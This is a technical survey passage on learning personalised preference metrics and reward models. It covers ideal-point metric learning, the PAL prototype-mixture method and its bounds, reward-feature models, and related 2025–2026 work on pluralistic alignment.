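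The second stage combines these partial metrics. If the subspace is a line in the direction of a unit vector b, the users' answers determine only one number, bᵀMb. With two features, a line along each axis gives M₁₁ and M₂₂, and the diagonal line between them gives (M₁₁ + M₂₂)/2 + M₁₂. If these three numbers are 1, 1 and 1.5, then M₁₂ must be 0.5. Each line adds one equation, so determining M takes at least d(d + 1)/2 lines.

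Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who made noisy choices between items with ten features. The items lay on 80 random lines, more than the minimum of 55. They judged that the method recovered the metric well even with two comparisons per user. In another test, each line had 60 users who answered four comparisons each. The error fell as the number of lines rose, and the estimates became useful at roughly the number of lines predicted by counting equations. The method also worked when items lay slightly off their lines and when users were more consistent than the model assumed.

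These gains depend on having very many groups. With 768 features, the method would need at least 295,296 lines, or at least 5,370 subspaces of ten dimensions each. It also does not reduce the minimum number of items. The authors left it to future work to find the subspaces in real data and to test the method on real people's answers.

### Users as mixtures of prototypes

In *PAL*, short for pluralistic alignment, Vinayak's group looked for structure in the users. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) released it as a preprint. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) presented it at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, with theoretical guarantees and Wang as an additional author.

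PAL is a method for building reward models, which are programs that score the output of an AI system, such as a chatbot's reply or a generated image, by how much people would like it. Developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of outputs. They then use the scores to train the AI system further, or to pick the best of several outputs.

Most reward models assume that everyone has the same preferences, so they treat disagreement as noise. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a question on which 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% prefer another. Always giving the majority's reply disappoints 49% of people every time, while varying the replies in proportion to their popularity disappoints everyone about half the time, so a system can do better only if it can tell the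 two groups apart.

The version of PAL closest to the 2022 model is PAL-A. It represents each user by an ideal point u, which is a weighted average of K prototypes:

u = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K.

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. All users share the prototypes p₁ to p_K, which the method learns from their answers, so nobody has to define the types of user beforehand. They also share a function f, usually a small neural network, that maps outputs and ideal points into a new space. A user prefers the output whose image under f is closer to the image of their ideal point u. For a new user, the system keeps f and the prototypes fixed and learns only the K weights.

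If f is linear, with f(x) = Ax for some matrix A, the squared distance becomes (x − u)ᵀAᵀA(x − u), which is a Mahalanobis metric with M = AᵀA. Chen and colleagues point out that Canal and colleagues had already studied the problem of learning this metric together with the ideal points. They describe the earlier methods as PAL-A with a linear f and no structure among the users. They also reuse the 2022 paper's change of variable and adapt its method of proof. The metric part of PAL-A therefore comes from *One for All*, and the mixture of prototypes was new.

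### What the prototypes save

With K prototypes, each user adds K − 1 unknowns instead of d, because the last of the K weights follows from the others. The prototypes add Kd unknowns, which all users share. The table gives the number of unknowns per user for 768 features and five prototypes.

| Users (N) | Unknowns per user, no prototypes | Unknowns per user, five prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | about 1,153 | about 394 |
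| 10,000 | about 798 | about 34 |
| 100,000 | about 771 | about 7 |

This figure only counts the unknowns per user, so that many comparisons may not be enough. With 10,000 users, almost 30 of each user's 34 unknowns are their share of the metric, so the figure keeps falling as more people join.

The impossibility theorem does not apply to prototypes because it assumes that every user's v can take any value. In PAL-A, v = Qw, where the columns of Q are the pseudo-ideal points of the prototypes and w holds the user's weights. Changing M would generally require values of v that no shared Q could produce. In the extreme case of K = 1, everyone has the same ideal point. Ann's and Ben's ideal points coincide only if M = 1, so one comparison from each now determines the metric. The same principle applies with more prototypes, but Chen and colleagues prove only that PAL-A can predict choices, not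 that it recovers the true M.

Their main theorem bounds the excess risk for users in the training data. On the same assumptions about the sizes of the entries as in 2022, and apart from logarithms, the bound is of order

√( (K + (d² + Kd)/N) / m ).

With enough users, each must answer on the order of K comparisons, compared with order d in the 2022 bound for a metric of any rank. Chen and colleagues ask for order d² users, although by their formula order d²/K is enough. They also write that the 2022 bound requires order d² users to reach its own rate, but that bound grows as d + d²/N, so order d users are enough. Canal and colleagues asked for no more than that when they analysed exact comparisons. With only d users, both bounds are of order d, so the better rate requires many users as well as prototypes.

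Another theorem gives a bound for new users. One term, of order √(K/m), comes from learning the new user's weights. The other, of order √((d² + dK²)/N), reflects how well the shared parts work for people outside the training data. Only more training users can shrink the second term. With 768 features, five prototypes and a penalty that ranges from 0 to 1 with a slope of at most 1, it falls below 1 only with more than about 197 million training users. Like the 2022 bounds, the theorem is therefore useful mainly for showing how fast the bound shrinks as data grows.

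Both theorems assume that the compared items come evenly from all directions, which may not be true of real text and image vectors. They also assume that training finds the best possible fit to the training answers. The 2022 program was guaranteed to find it because its optimization problem was convex. In PAL-A, Q and w are both unknown and multiply each other, so the problem is no longer convex even when f is linear. PAL uses gradient descent, which improves the fit in small steps and may stop short of the best one.

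### How well PAL predicts

The strongest results come from PAL-B, a variant these theorems do not cover. Someone may want a long answer to one question and a short answer to another, so PAL-B replaces the fixed ideal point with a function of the prompt. Each user's function is a weighted average of K prototype functions. The score depends on the angle between vectors instead of the distance between them. Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default and report that PAL-A can usually compete with it but may take more engineering.

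On summaries of Reddit posts, the larger version of PAL-B predicted 92.8% of choices correctly for users in the training data and 91.6% for new users, given ten answers from each. P-DPO, an earlier personalised method, scored about 91% and 55% respectively. P-DPO is a weak baseline for new users because it treats them all alike and learns nothing from their answers. The task was also easy to personalise, because summary length determined each user's preference in this version of the data. The majority always preferred the longer summary and the minority the shorter one, so PAL-B's two prototypes matched the number of user types.

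On the Pick-a-Pic dataset, which contains real choices between generated images, PAL-B scored 70.5% and PickScore 68.0% on test items that did not overlap with PickScore's training data. PAL-B has about 6 million trained parameters on top of a fixed image model, compared with nearly a billion for PickScore. But PAL also beat PickScore with K = 1, which gives every user the same preferences, so the improvement is little evidence that personalisation helps.

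Chen and colleagues suspect that the data are too uniform. When different people judged the same pair of images, they agreed 94% of the time in the training set and always agreed in the validation and test sets. The people who collected such datasets often gave the judges written criteria, so the answers reflect the criteria as much as the judges' own tastes. To create disagreement, Chen and colleagues added colour filters to some images and made one group of simulated users prefer red tones and another blue. PAL-B then scored up to 95.2%, against 75.4% for a model with one preference for everyone. This confirms that PAL can separate groups that differ sharply, but neither the summaries nor the images show whether real users differ in a way that a few prototypes can capture.

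### Users whom the prototypes miss

A weighted average of prototypes always lies in their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. For two prototypes, this is the line segment between them, and for three it is usually a triangle. Suppose two prototypes represent summaries of 50 and 200 words, and a new user's ideal is 20 words. The closest the model can place this user is 50, so it wrongly predicts that the user will choose 60 words over 20.

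Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to new users outside the hull, and they suggest adding or updating prototypes as such users arrive. Barreto and colleagues, discussing a 2024 workshop version of the work, raise the same objection and add that limiting the weights makes the model harder to train. Users with unusual tastes are the most likely to fall outside the hull. Canal and colleagues worried about the same users when they warned that a shared metric might fit only the majority.

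Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a reward-feature model instead. A neural network gives each output several scores, called reward features, and a user's reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights can be any numbers, including negative ones, so the model can represent a user who dislikes what everyone in the training data liked. To adapt to a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and finds the weights by logistic regression, which is a convex problem.

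The reward-feature model can represent ideal points, although it doesn't use them explicitly. Under the 2022 model, a user's liking for item x is, up to a constant, −xᵀMx − vᵀx. This is a weighted sum of d + 1 features. One is xᵀMx, which has weight −1 for every user, and the others are the d original features, whose weights are the components of −v. With K prototypes, K + 1 features are enough. The reward-feature model drops the restrictions on the weights and learns the features freely.

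Allowing negative weights in PAL-A would extend the segment between two prototypes to the whole line through them, but the model still could not represent a user off that line. Similarly, a reward-feature model cannot represent a taste that depends on something none of its features measures.

In their main experiment, Barreto and colleagues simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. With ten answers from each of 500 new users, a model with 32 learned features correctly predicted 70.5% of choices, compared with 62.6% for a model that treated everyone alike. Learning personal weights for the second model's existing features raised its accuracy only to 62.9%, so it mattered that the 32 features were learned from data that distinguished between users. The simulated users chose by a weighted sum of the properties, as the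 model assumes, and the experiment did not include PAL for comparison.

They also advise on how to divide a fixed number of answers among users. Their bound on the gap between a model's training error and its error in general is smallest when every answer comes from a different person, but it assumes the model already has its weights. A model that still has to learn its weights can fit one answer per person with almost any features, just as any metric could fit Ann's and Ben's answers. So in practice each training user has to answer more than one question.

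All of these methods need to know which answers came from the same person. Barreto and colleagues consider this a small requirement, because whoever collected the answers had that information. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey that includes PAL among the methods for handling diverse preferences, lists annotators' identities as often missing in practice.

Other researchers have since built on shared features and personal weights. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a way to simulate a jury whose members have different preferences. It starts from LoRe, which resembles the reward-feature model except that its weights, like PAL's, must be nonnegative and add up to 1. In the experiments, some users could put negative weight on features that others weighted positively, which directly loosens the convex-hull restriction.

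Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks when such models can learn efficiently from a fixed set of users. He measures regret, the total reward that users lose while the system is not yet giving each of them the best reply. He proves that regret can stay below a fixed limit, however long the system runs, if the users' weights are diverse enough to cover every direction in feature space in which an error could change some user's best reply. Otherwise, regret grows at least logarithmically for a broad class of learning methods. The proof assumes that each user's best reply beats the alternatives by a clear margin.

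Kang also describes the evidence for personalisation as mixed. Some researchers report that personalised reward models beat ordinary ones, but Rezk and colleagues found in 2025 that ordinary models often did as well or better, in predicting people's choices and in the quality of the resulting outputs.
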